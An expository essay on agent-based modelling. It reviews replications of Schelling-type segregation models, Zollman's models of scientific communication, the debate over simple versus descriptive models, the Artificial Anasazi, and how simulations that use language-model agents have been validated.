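Schelling's households also have a sharp threshold. If it is one half, they are as content with 51 percent of their own group as with 100. In *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change*, Bruch and Mare (2006) asked whether the segregation depended on the threshold being sharp. Their model had two equal groups on a grid of 500 by 500 homes, 15 percent of them vacant. Households sometimes chose against their preferences. The chance of choosing a home was proportional to e^(*βf*), where *f* is how attractive the home is and *β* is the strength of the preference. With *β* = 0 households choose at random, and with a very large *β* they always choose the best home.

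In the threshold version, *f* is 1 if at least half the neighbours belong to the household's own group and 0 if not. In the linear version, *f* is the share of neighbours who belong to the household's own group. Bruch and Mare measured segregation with the index of dissimilarity, which is 0 when every district has the same mix as the city and 1 when the groups share no district. After a million steps, the threshold version was highly segregated, but the linear version had levelled off at an index of about 0.1. They concluded that high segregation requires thresholds. Since people in surveys seemed to respond gradually to the make-up of a neighbourhood, they doubted that preferences alone could explain segregation in American cities.

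Bruch and Mare's article won three prizes, but van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2007) could not replicate its results in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change*. They wrote the program twice, with different programmers and programming languages, and both programs gave different results from the article's. Bruch and Mare had reported that the linear version of the model stayed mixed at both *β* = 1 and *β* = 55. In the replication, it stayed mixed at *β* = 1, but its dissimilarity was 0.53 higher at *β* = 55.

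At *β* = 1, a household with linear preferences chooses almost at random. Given a choice between a home with 60 percent of its own group nearby and one with 40 percent, it takes the first only 55 percent of the time. At *β* = 55, it takes the first practically always.

Van de Rijt and colleagues also worked out a small case by hand, with two groups, two neighbourhoods and linear preferences. Each group starts in its own neighbourhood, and everyone chooses again at every step. With *β* = 1, the share of each group still in its original neighbourhood falls from 100 percent to 73, 61 and 56, and eventually to 50. With *β* = 3, it falls to 95, then 94, and stops at about 93. When *β* is below 2, each mistaken move makes the next one more likely until the neighbourhoods are fully mixed, whereas above 2 the preference is strong enough to keep the groups apart.

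In their reply, *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation*, Bruch and Mare (2008) confirmed that their code had contained an error and that the findings for stronger linear preferences were wrong. They kept the narrower claim that thresholds produce more segregation than gradual preferences when preferences are mild, with *β* below about 5.

Bruch and Mare also found an artefact in their critics' work. Van de Rijt and colleagues had reported that strong linear preferences produce more segregation than strong thresholds, but they had stopped after a million steps. Bruch and Mare ran the program for many millions more. The linear city reached its maximum segregation after about three million steps, while the threshold city kept catching up. Run length is also an assumption, and stopping at a million steps had reversed the conclusion.

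The reply also qualifies the studies of people who want to mix. Black respondents in a 1992 survey of Detroit were fairly content with a wide range of mixes, and when everyone in the simulation shared these preferences, dissimilarity was only about 0.1. By contrast, households in Pancs and Vriend's model are fully content only with an exact half, so a single new arrival can make them less content. Pancs and Vriend suggested in 2007 that their result casts some doubt on policies that promote openness to diversity. But such policies might work if they made people comfortable with many mixes rather than attached to one.

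### Small changes to the rules of movement

In *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience*, Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues (2025) kept Schelling's threshold but varied the rules for moving, which modellers often mention only in passing. For instance, households might search nearby or anywhere, and accept any vacant home, any better one, or only one that fully satisfied them. The researchers compared 54 sets of rules, mostly on a grid about 100 squares across where households counted everyone within ten squares as a neighbour.

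| What happens as households demand more neighbours like themselves | Sets of rules |
|---|---|
| The city becomes segregated and stays so | 14 |
| The city becomes segregated, then mixed again at high demands | 20 |
| The city never clearly becomes segregated | 10 |
| The outcome depends on how far households search | 10 |

Even where segregation appears, the rules affect how many similar neighbours households must demand to produce it. If households want full satisfaction and search the whole grid, the city segregates once they demand about 35 percent similar neighbours. If they take the nearest suitable home, the threshold is about 45 percent, unless the grid is nearly full. So at a demand of 40 percent, one modeller could report a segregated city and another a mixed one. With Schelling's small neighbourhoods, the threshold is about 30 percent.

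Boke and colleagues trace the return to mixing at high demands to the rule that a home is either satisfactory or worthless. If households want 80 percent of a large neighbourhood to be like them, a random starting grid contains almost no such place. The city then stays mixed, because households that insist on a satisfactory home don't move and households that accept any vacancy keep moving at random. If households may instead move to any home that is better than their present one, they gradually build up areas of their own, and the city stays segregated at high demands. The "integration that everyone hates" that Hayes found is therefore probably an artefact of the all-or-nothing rule.

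These tests support Schelling's general claim that mild preferences can produce strong segregation, but not any particular figure for how mild they can be. The figure of 30 percent, for example, depends on the size of a neighbourhood on the checkerboard, so it can't be treated as a fact about cities.

### Results that are too robust

The variants strengthen Schelling's warning against inferring people's motives from the pattern of a city. Muldoon and colleagues suggest that Schelling's result may even be "too robust". A fragile result, which appears only under specific conditions, can be more informative if researchers can check that those conditions hold in a real city.

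A result that passes every theoretical test may still fail to match the world. Cerqueti, De Benedictis and Leone Sciabolazza (2021) point out that segregation across American metropolitan regions, measured by the index of dissimilarity, has fallen markedly since the 1970s. Schelling's model and its extensions don't explain this decline. Changes in law or attitudes might explain it, but a modeller would have to add them to the model.

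Many of these variants also assume that all members of a group want the same thing. *Behavioral and Topological Heterogeneities in Network Versions of Schelling's Segregation Model* (Deter and Sayama, 2024) reports that segregation fell in earlier simulations by Xie and Zhou when tolerance varied from person to person, as it does in surveys. Other researchers had let some households have more neighbours than others and found little effect. Deter and Sayama combined the two changes, and segregation fell as both kinds of variation increased. Tolerant households settled in densely connected areas and pushed intolerant households into sparsely connected ones, so the city also became divided by tolerance.

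### Whether scientists should communicate less

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman models a community of scientists comparing an old treatment with a new one. They know the old treatment's success rate, but they don't know that the new one is slightly better. Each scientist starts with a random opinion of the new treatment. In every round, those who think it is better try it on a number of patients, and the others use the old one. Everyone then updates their opinion based on their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from.

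If all the scientists come to think that the new treatment is worse, nobody tries it again, and the community never finds out that it was better. When every scientist sees everyone else's results, a run of bad luck can discourage the whole community at once. When the scientists form a ring and each hears from only two colleagues, some of them miss the unlucky results and keep testing. In Zollman's simulations, the ring settled on the better treatment more often than the fully connected community, though it took longer.

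Zollman later applied the idea to research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in more than a thousand stomach biopsies, and most researchers gave up the hypothesis that bacteria cause ulcers. The hypothesis turned out to be right, but researchers took another three decades to return to it. If fewer of them had heard about the study, some might have kept looking for bacteria.

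Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested how far the finding extends in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They kept Zollman's rules but varied the number of scientists, the number of patients per round and the difference between the treatments. The ring had a noticeable advantage only in a small part of this range, where few scientists, small trials and a tiny difference between treatments made the problem very hard. Elsewhere, both communities nearly always found the better treatment, and the fully connected one found it sooner.

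Limiting communication protects scientists only from misleading results, and these are rarer when the difference between the treatments is larger. Suppose the old treatment works for 50 percent of patients and the new one for 50.1 percent. In a trial with 1,000 patients, the new treatment then has a 46 percent chance of curing fewer than half, so nearly half of such trials are misleading. If the new treatment works for 55 percent, the chance is less than one in a thousand.

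Zollman's finding holds under the conditions he studied and, unlike Bruch and Mare's original claim, did not come from a programming error. It may explain how a community could abandon a good idea too early. Rosenstock and colleagues object to using it as general advice because communicating less helps in a few cases and slows research down in most. A funding agency that wanted to apply it would first need to know how often experiments in a particular field give misleading results.

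## What added detail can buy, from rich data to language-model agents

Zollman's model contains no evidence about any particular field of research. Some modellers think models should include such evidence from the start. They know that a detailed simulation is harder to check and easier to overfit, but think many simple models have too little connection with the world to be worth checking.

### Starting simple or starting with the evidence

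The usual advice about agent-based models is the army slogan "keep it simple, stupid". Axelrod (2005), a political scientist, defends it in *Advancing the Art of Simulation in the Social Sciences*. He wants the complexity to be in the results rather than the assumptions. He argues that researchers and their readers have limited cognitive ability, so when a simulation produces a surprise, it helps if they can understand everything that went into it. He once spent several weeks finding out whether a counterintuitive result came from his model or from a bug. Simple assumptions also make it more realistic for other people to replicate the work.

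Bruce Edmonds and Scott Moss answered Axelrod's slogan with their own, "keep it descriptive, stupid". *Simple or complicated agent-based models?* (Sun, Lorscheid and Millington, 2016) treats theirs as the main challenge to his. Edmonds and Moss want modellers to start with the most straightforward description of the target that the evidence supports, including anecdotes and expert opinion, and to simplify later only where the model and the evidence justify it. They illustrated this with a simulation of household water use in which people influence each other.

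To model the street with Christmas lights, a modeller who followed Axelrod would start with copying and add the half-price sale only if copying alone didn't work. One who followed Edmonds and Moss would first talk to the residents and put everything they described into the program, including the sale, the visiting grandchildren and a quarrel at number 40 over a flashing reindeer. She would then remove the reindeer from the program and check whether the results changed.

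The two routes can lead to different models, because details may depend on each other. Suppose nobody on another street owns any lights or a ladder. A modeller adds a sale on lights to her simple model, and it has no effect because nobody can reach the gutter. She removes the sale and adds a shared ladder, which also has no effect because nobody has lights to hang. She concludes that neither matters. If she had started with both, she would have seen that removing either one leaves the street dark.

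Starting with every detail has the opposite weakness. If either a sale or a gift of lights from the council would be enough to light the street, removing just one has no effect, and the modeller may conclude that it is irrelevant. A modeller who started with neither would notice the effect of the first one she added. Testing details in pairs would solve both problems, but a model with 20 details has 190 pairs to test.

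Edmonds (2010), in *Bootstrapping Knowledge About Social Phenomena Using Simulation Models*, argues more generally that learning about the world from a model takes three steps: translating observations into the model, working out what follows inside it, and translating the result back. A simpler model makes the second step more reliable but often makes the two translations less reliable, because it needs assumptions that are unlikely to hold anywhere. Suppose a modeller is 99 percent sure of her mathematics but only 50 percent sure of each translation. If the three steps are independent, she can be about 25 percent sure of her conclusion. With a messier simulation and 80 percent confidence in each step, she could be 51 percent sure.

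Edmonds also complains that many simulations represent the modeller's mental picture of a process rather than anything people have observed. He thinks these models are good for training intuition but shouldn't count as scientific knowledge. Ecologists have made a similar point. Evans, Grimm, Weisberg and colleagues (2013) write that a simple demonstration model shows at best that certain principles are sufficient to produce a phenomenon.

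Defenders of simplicity often hope that every phenomenon has a model that is simple enough to understand and good enough to be informative. Edmonds (2023), in *The inevitable "layering" of models to extend the reach of our understanding*, calls this an incredibly strong assumption. He is right that nothing guarantees it, but some phenomena may have no adequate model at all, whether simple or complicated.

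The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Axelrod accepts that a model for predicting interest rates three months ahead may need quite complicated assumptions, and that a simulator for training a supertanker's crew has to be accurate. Edmonds and Moss accept simplification as long as the detailed model comes first. They mainly disagree about how to model a social process when the aim is to understand it and there is a lot of evidence about it. Descriptive modelling seems the better choice if the evidence covers most of the details. Otherwise the modeller has to guess values, as the team that simulated smallpox in Portland did.

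A descriptive modeller can also test her model against more kinds of evidence. Edmonds and Moss (2005), in *Sociology and simulation*, recommend comparing a model with individuals' accounts of their behaviour as well as with statistics about the whole, such as extreme values that are more common than a bell curve allows and large changes that come in bursts. For example, the simulated herring that always turned left or right would have passed a test of the school's shape but failed a test of how individual fish behave.

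### Matching several patterns at once

Ecologists have a more systematic way to decide how much detail to include. In pattern-oriented modelling, developed by Volker Grimm, Steven Railsback and others, the modeller uses several patterns observed at different scales to decide what the model must contain, choose between versions and set parameters. *From known to unknown unknowns through pattern-oriented modelling* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes these patterns as filters.

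The street example shows why several patterns are better than one. Copying and a half-price sale can both explain why every house ends up lit. But suppose only 20 of the 100 houses are lit so far. If households copy when at least two of their four nearest neighbours are lit, the next house to light up will have at least two lit neighbours. If the sale persuades households at random, the chance of this is only 18 percent. If five houses in different parts of the street light up on the same evening because of the sale, the chance that all five have at least two lit neighbours is about one in 5,000. A record of the order in which the houses lit up can therefore separate two explanations that fit the final count equally well.

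Checking several patterns can also rule out many wrong models. Suppose there are 1,000 wrong models and one in ten matches each pattern by luck. Checking one pattern leaves 100, and checking three leaves one. This works only if the patterns are independent. The number of lit houses on a street and the street's electricity bill are nearly the same pattern, so checking the second after the first would rule out very few additional models.

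A model needs enough detail to be tested in these ways. We can compare a forest model with the heights of real trees only if it includes tree height. BEFORE, the more detailed of the two beech forest models, predicted that neighbouring trees in the canopy differ in age by 60 years on average. Wang and colleagues report that surveys from decades earlier confirmed this. The confirmed prediction is better evidence for the model than its match to the forest's patchiness, because the modellers had set out to reproduce the patches but had not used the age difference. It also shows that adding components can make a model more constrained, as long as the new components produce checkable output.

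Wang and colleagues argue that models are most useful at intermediate complexity. They call this range the Medawar zone, after the biologist Peter Medawar, who advised scientists to choose problems that are neither trivial nor hopeless. As a model becomes more complex, it becomes more realistic but harder to handle. In very complex models, modellers often feed in recorded data where they don't understand the mechanism, and the model can then reproduce only behaviour that people have already seen. A modeller who programmed each household to put up lights on last year's date, for example, couldn't find out what would happen if the shop closed.

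Avoiding both extremes is sensible advice, but it leaves open how much detail a modeller should include. Suppose complexity *x* runs from 0 to 1, ease of handling is 1 − *x*, and usefulness is realism multiplied by ease of handling. If realism rises in proportion to *x*, usefulness peaks at one half. It peaks at one third if realism rises with the square root of *x*, and at two thirds if realism rises with the square. If we add realism and ease of handling instead of multiplying them, the first case has no peak.

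There is also no agreed way to measure *x*. Sun and colleagues suggest counting lines of code or adding up the parameters of the whole model, of each agent type and of each submodel, but they admit both methods are crude. They also warn that more complicated rules don't always produce more complex behaviour. In one study of Conway's Game of Life, the original rules gave more varied structures than some more complicated versions.

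Modellers of human societies should also be careful about relying on successes in ecology. *Agent-Based Modelling of Social-Ecological Systems*, a review of models that combine people with their natural environment, points out that human decisions are far harder to represent than those of animals or plants. One difficulty is that people, unlike trees, can change their behaviour after reading about it.

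### The Artificial Anasazi

One of the best-known attempts to reproduce real history is a simulation of Long House Valley in Arizona from 800 to 1350. Pueblo farmers, whom archaeologists used to call the Anasazi, grew maize there and had left the valley by the end of that period. Archaeologists have estimated the number of households for each year, and annual estimates of soil dryness also exist. According to *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior*, the simulation was originally meant to test whether the environment could have caused the farmers' disappearance.

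Each agent is a household of five people that needs 800 kilograms of maize a year. It can store maize for up to two years and farms a plot within 1,600 metres of its home. New households split off from old ones and take a third of the stored maize with them. The harvest from a plot is

harvest = *y* × *q* × *H* × (1 + *ε*),

where *y* is the expected yield for that part of the valley in that year's weather and *q* is the quality of the soil. *H* is an adjustment that applies to the whole valley, and *ε* is a random number with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *σ*.

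The default values are *H* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, but the model fits the archaeological record best with an *H* of about 0.56 and a *σ* of 0.4. These changes greatly affect the food supply. In the north of the valley, *y* is 617 kilograms in the driest years, 821 in ordinary ones and 1,153 in the wettest. For a plot of average quality (*q* = 1), the chance of harvesting enough for one household is then as follows:

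| Weather | Default values | Tuned values |
|---|---|---|
| Driest years | Less than 1 percent | Less than 1 percent |
| Ordinary years | 60 percent | 3 percent |
| Wettest years | Almost 100 percent | 28 percent |

After tuning, only the better plots can reliably support anyone, so the valley has room for far fewer households.

Robert Axtell and colleagues reported in 2002 that their tuned model closely followed the rise and fall of the real population. Janssen (2009), in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, rebuilt the model to find out why. He found that its success depends on two parameters that adjust the valley's carrying capacity, the number of households it can feed. He also found that simulating households, with rules for farming, storing and splitting up, improved the fit only modestly over a much simpler model in which the population always equals the carrying capacity.

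The best-fitting values of *H* support this conclusion. According to *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, *H* is 0.56 with households and either 0.54 or 0.56 without them, depending on the measure of fit. The adjustment is almost the same without households because it mostly concerns maize.

The Artificial Anasazi was built to find out how much the environment could explain, and the answer seems to be a great deal, at least for changes in population size. The simulated valley could still feed a smaller number of households at the end, when the real valley was empty, which suggests that hunger was not the only reason the last families left. But the good fit is weak evidence about how households made decisions, since a model without any decisions fits nearly as well.

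Critics have also objected that the model is only one candidate explanation. *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior* treats this as an advantage and re-examines how households choose their plots. If Janssen is right, though, quite different rules for choosing plots may fit the population record about equally well. To distinguish between these rules, researchers would probably need data on other patterns, such as which parts of the valley people farmed in each period.

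### Forecasts for economies and epidemics

In 2023 the economist Sebastian Poledna and three colleagues published a model of the Austrian economy with millions of agents. They built it from national accounts, census data, business records and tables of what each industry buys from the others. They compared its forecasts with those of two standard kinds of model, using data not used in the fitting. One was a vector autoregression, a small statistical model that predicts quantities such as output and inflation from their recent values. The other was a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium model, in which a few representative households and firms plan ahead. Poledna and colleagues concluded that theirs was the first agent-based model that could compete with both.

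This is an achievement, because the model could easily have failed the comparison. But someone who only wants next year's growth rate gains little from simulating millions of agents if a handful of equations does about as well. The detail is more useful for questions the small model can't answer, such as how closing restaurants would affect breweries. Poledna and colleagues used their model to forecast the effects of Austria's COVID-19 lockdown and could break the forecasts down by industry.

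Detail can matter more in models of epidemics. The standard simple model, SIR, divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely (2025), in *From reductionism to realism*, value it because researchers can analyse it mathematically, but call it overly simplistic because it treats everyone alike.

Suppose each infectious person meets ten others and has a 9 percent chance of infecting each of them. One case then leads to 0.9 new cases on average, so the outbreak dies out. Now suppose that half the population meets two people and the other half meets 18. The average is still ten. But someone who meets nine times as many people is also nine times as likely to catch the disease, so most of those infected come from the busy half. If people meet at random in proportion to how many contacts they have, the average infected person meets

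(2 × 2 + 18 × 18) / (2 + 18) = 16.4

others. Each case then leads to about 1.5 new ones, and the outbreak grows.

A health department that used the first model would be unprepared for the epidemic. But the second model corrects the mistake with only two kinds of people, without simulating the 1.5 million inhabitants of Portland. Added detail matters when it concerns something that strongly affects the result, and a modeller can often use a small model to find out whether it does before building a large one.

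Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues go further and argue that biologists should generally prefer realism to parsimony. They point out that minimal models have had little success in biology, while machine-learning models with huge numbers of parameters have had a lot. The comparison with machine learning is weak because the fitting procedures behind double descent don't carry over to most simulations. Their better argument is that agent-based models represent mechanisms that people can inspect. A researcher can close the schools in such a model and follow what happens, which is much harder with a neural network trained only to predict case numbers.

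### Agents that run on language models

A language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Since 2023, researchers have used these models to decide what each agent does in agent-based simulations. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, trace the idea to a simulated town, similar to the computer game The Sims, whose inhabitants began to behave in recognisably human ways.

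On the street with Christmas lights, one evening for one household might go like this.

1. The program retrieves a description of the agent, for example a retired bus driver who lives alone at number 40.
2. It searches the agent's stored memories for relevant ones, such as last year's quarrel about the reindeer.
3. It combines these with the present situation (two of the four nearest houses are lit) and a list of possible actions, and sends the whole text to the language model as a prompt.
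4. The language model writes a reply, which may include a plan or an explanation as well as a decision.
5. The program finds the decision in the reply, switches the lights on or leaves them off, and stores a note of what happened.

The program then does the same for the next household. Agents can also send each other messages, which become part of the next prompt.

Language-model agents mainly make a simulation's output look more human. A simulated bus driver can hold a grudge, hear a rumour or change his mind after a conversation without anyone writing a rule for it. This seems to answer one of the oldest complaints about agent-based models, that real people don't follow two or three rules. But the rule that turns a situation into a decision now consists of billions of parameters, and we don't know whether they work anything like a real driver's reasons. Nobody can read and object to them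 as they could to Schelling's threshold, so the simulation loses much of the openness to inspection that Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues value in agent-based models.

Larooij and Törnberg examined how researchers had validated 35 of these simulations, which they found through earlier surveys and a search in March 2025. Subjective evidence was the main evidence in 22 studies and the only evidence in 15. Often the researchers themselves, paid online workers or another language model judged whether the agents were believable. Language models have improved a great deal since then, which makes believability a weaker test, because a model that writes better can make a wrong decision sound more natural.

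Comparison with human data doesn't always help either, because researchers may compare the wrong thing. Researchers who simulate a social network usually want to know how changing its algorithm would affect its users, but Larooij and Törnberg found that many such studies checked whether the agents' posts resembled real posts. When people reply and to whom matters much more, unless the algorithm uses the style of a post. One of the better designs in their review simulated online shoppers, using part of each customer's purchase history to set up an agent and the rest to test whether the agent bought the same things.

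### From accurate individuals to an accurate crowd

In the most careful test of individual agents, reported in 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model, which answered survey questions in that person's place. The agents matched about 69 percent of people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated only about 81 percent of their own answers. The agents were therefore 85 percent as accurate as the people themselves in reproducing the original answers.

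This is far better evidence than a judge's impression, but it comes from individuals who answer questions separately. In an agent-based model they influence each other, and small errors can compound. Suppose that in a large town each household with lights persuades 0.9 others on average, each of those persuades another 0.9, and so on. Each original household then leads to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 lit houses, including itself. If the simulated households are slightly more suggestible and the figure is 0.95, the total is 20, so an error of less than 6 percent in how individuals respond doubles the collective result.

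Language-model agents do seem to make errors of this kind. In one study that Larooij and Törnberg describe, researchers gave comments on a simulated Reddit an initial like or dislike, and the agents followed that first reaction more strongly than people do. The simulated effects in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* were also too large, and correcting them required records of real customers from before each test. A researcher can't make this correction when simulating an untried policy in a town with no records.

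### Prompts and prior knowledge

The wording of a prompt is also a parameter, although modellers rarely count it as one. Suppose one modeller tells her agents that they like to join in, and another tells hers that they don't want to stand out. Either description fits people who copy their neighbours, but the first might lead a household to put up lights after seeing one lit house, and the second only after seeing two. On the original street, every house ends up lit in every run if households need to see one lit house, but in only six runs out of ten if they need to see two.

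If each sentence in a ten-sentence prompt could be written in three equally reasonable ways, the prompt has 59,049 possible versions. According to Larooij and Törnberg, researchers usually calibrate these simulations by rewriting the prompt until the agents seem believable. This is tuning without a list of the values tried or a clear measure of fit. But at least one team in the review deliberately changed its prompts to see whether the agents would form a different kind of social network.

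Simulating a street of 100 households for 30 evenings takes 3,000 replies from the language model, so checking many prompts takes a lot of computation. Larooij and Törnberg found that none of the 35 studies carried out the sensitivity analysis needed to show which settings matter, and that most relied on a single run. On the original street, a single run would show only one of the two possible outcomes. Seven runs would have a 97 percent chance of showing both, but would take 21,000 replies for each version of the prompt.

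A cheaper language model would make these checks easier, but its training text might still contain the expected result. Several studies in the review had agents play the Ultimatum Game or similar games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. People often refuse offers they consider unfair, and many textbooks describe this. An agent that refuses a low offer may therefore be reproducing those descriptions rather than simulating a person who feels insulted. Language-model households might likewise sort themselves into separate neighbourhoods because the training text contains so many descriptions of Schelling's model.

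Held-back data normally protects a modeller against this sort of mistake, but it may not if she uses a language model, because she usually can't know whether that data was in the model's training text.

Researchers can try to disguise the case. One team simulated wars between unnamed countries and compared the results with runs where the names were visible or some facts were false. Removing names may not be enough, since a prompt about an empire whose heir has just been assassinated is easy to recognise. False facts make a better test, because an agent that ignores them is probably relying on its training data. Researchers could also test the simulation on events after the language model's training ended, though they would need more recent events for each newer model.

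What language models have learned from their training text mostly stops being a problem when the target is itself a group of AI agents, because that learning is part of the system under study. For example, one team studied whether agents on Chirper.ai, a social network populated by language models, tended to connect with others like themselves.

### Who needs the detail

Sun and colleagues think the dispute between simple and descriptive modelling largely disappears once modellers state their purposes. They recommend simple models for building theories and detailed ones for questions about a particular place. The examples here mostly support them, but a question about a particular place doesn't always need a detailed model. For example, a model that includes weather and soil but no households accounts for most of the population of Long House Valley.

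Extra detail has been worth the effort mainly when the user needs an answer at that level of detail, such as the effect of a lockdown on one industry, or when the detail made new tests possible, as in the beech forest. It has done less for forecasts of a single total. It often hinders explanation of a general mechanism, because the modeller has to work out which of many parts produced the result. Simulations with language-model agents can suggest hypotheses and may help researchers try out a questionnaire before giving it to people. They may eventually be valuable for studying rumours or arguments, which depend on what people say and which simple rules represent badly. So far, they have provided little reliable evidence about how human crowds behave.

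Modellers can also add detail for reasons unrelated to a model's purpose. Sun and colleagues note that stakeholders often ask "Have you considered …?" and that modellers are tempted to add whatever the stakeholders mention. They also warn against mixing abstract rules with realistic data. For example, running Schelling's households on a street map of Chicago would make the result look like a forecast for Chicago, although the rule for moving would be no more accurate than on the checkerboard.

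Janssen's comparison with a valley without households is a good example for other checks. A modeller who has built a street of talking households can replace the language model with the rule about two lit neighbours and run the simulation again. If the lights spread the same way, the conversations added nothing to the result. If they spread differently, the modeller still has to find out which version is closer to a real street. A few of the studies that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed compared their models with conventional agent-based models in this way.
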